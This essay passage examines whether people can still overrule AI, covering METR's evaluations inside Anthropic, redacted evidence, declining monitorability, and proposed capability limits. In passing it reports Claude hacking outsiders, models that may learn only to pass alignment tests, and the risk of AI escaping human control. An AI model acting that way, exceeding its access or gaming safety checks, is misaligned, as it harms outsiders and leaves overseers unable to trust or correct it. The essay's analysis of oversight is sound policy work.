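People can overrule AI in several ways that animals cannot overrule their keepers. People build AI systems and can choose what these systems are able to do. They can also explain their objections, organise, make laws and bring in experts. By late 2026, however, some of these advantages were less secure than they seem.

People still build AI systems, but AI does a growing share of the work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for, among other things, letting Claude lead 26 percent of its AI development tasks. Anthropic has set a threshold meant to give early warning of the risks of automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, agreed with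 the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, that models are becoming harder to oversee.

Unlike a zoo elephant, people can object to an institution's public statements, and speaking up does have some effect. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, but later walked back that claim. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's criticisms at length and accepted some of them. He also wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day.

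If the shop owner dislikes how her agent behaves, she can cancel her subscription, but the company will hardly notice. It would notice if thousands of customers left together, and it might notice if staff refused to work on a product. Organising a joint refusal is harder than complaining alone, and it works best while people can still manage without the product.

Legislators can compel companies, but companies also influence the laws. A leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules. Calvin objected that the bill would make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and pointed out that it had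 argued for a stronger version of SB 53, a California AI safety law, than the one that passed. Companies often know the technology best, so legislators have good reason to listen to them. But a company that helps write the rules also helps decide when someone may overrule it. Zoos do something similar through their own association, the AZA.

### Outside experts at Anthropic

A captive animal can't ask outside experts to assess its keeper, but the public can get such an assessment of an AI company if the company lets experts in. Anthropic is an informative case because it has recently given outsiders unusually close access.

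The terms on which METR evaluates Anthropic's models have changed quickly. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR (2026) approved the final text and took no payment. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

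EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, desks and much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts as sensitive.

METR had already written one review under the older terms, using only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have blocked or cut it but did neither. In that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They gave less credit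 to safeguards and training, called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

If the models are safe mainly because they can't do much harm, they will become less safe as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. This is a good argument for letting outsiders see more, because someone who could read only the public version would have been too reassured.

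In the first assessment under the closer arrangement, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in October 2026. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR was free to disclose the cuts and list what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see, some of which METR thought could be read in several ways.

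Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough, and because Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An auditor with such ties to a client might have to withdraw.

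The ties are a reasonable concern, but METR's published criticisms suggest that they haven't silenced it. The point about authority is more serious. Anthropic compares the arrangement to government examiners working inside large banks. But a bank can't send its examiners home, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably end the arrangement, much as a zoo can remove a barrier that no outside rule requires. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If a law guaranteed the evaluators access, Anthropic couldn't withdraw it.

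Even with a guaranteed right to inspect, evaluators would still need to know what to look for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught their models only to do well on the tests. Unlike a zoo inspector, who knows what an elephant barrier should look like, an inspector at an AI company often has to work out what would count as a barrier. For now, publishing the evidence would let more people help with that.

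### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. For example, a company might have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing a limit.

Such limits address Sparrow's second premise, since people could keep the power to overrule AI by stopping development before AI could defeat them. But whoever decides that the safeguards are adequate could also let a company pass the limit too early. If companies decide for themselves, the limit depends on their restraint, as a dog's stop signal depends on its owner's. The companies would also need to set the limit well below the point at which an AI could resist it, and nobody knows where that point is.

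They would also need a way to measure the gap. One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and better predictions would lower it. But a limit on perplexity might lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became much harder to overrule.
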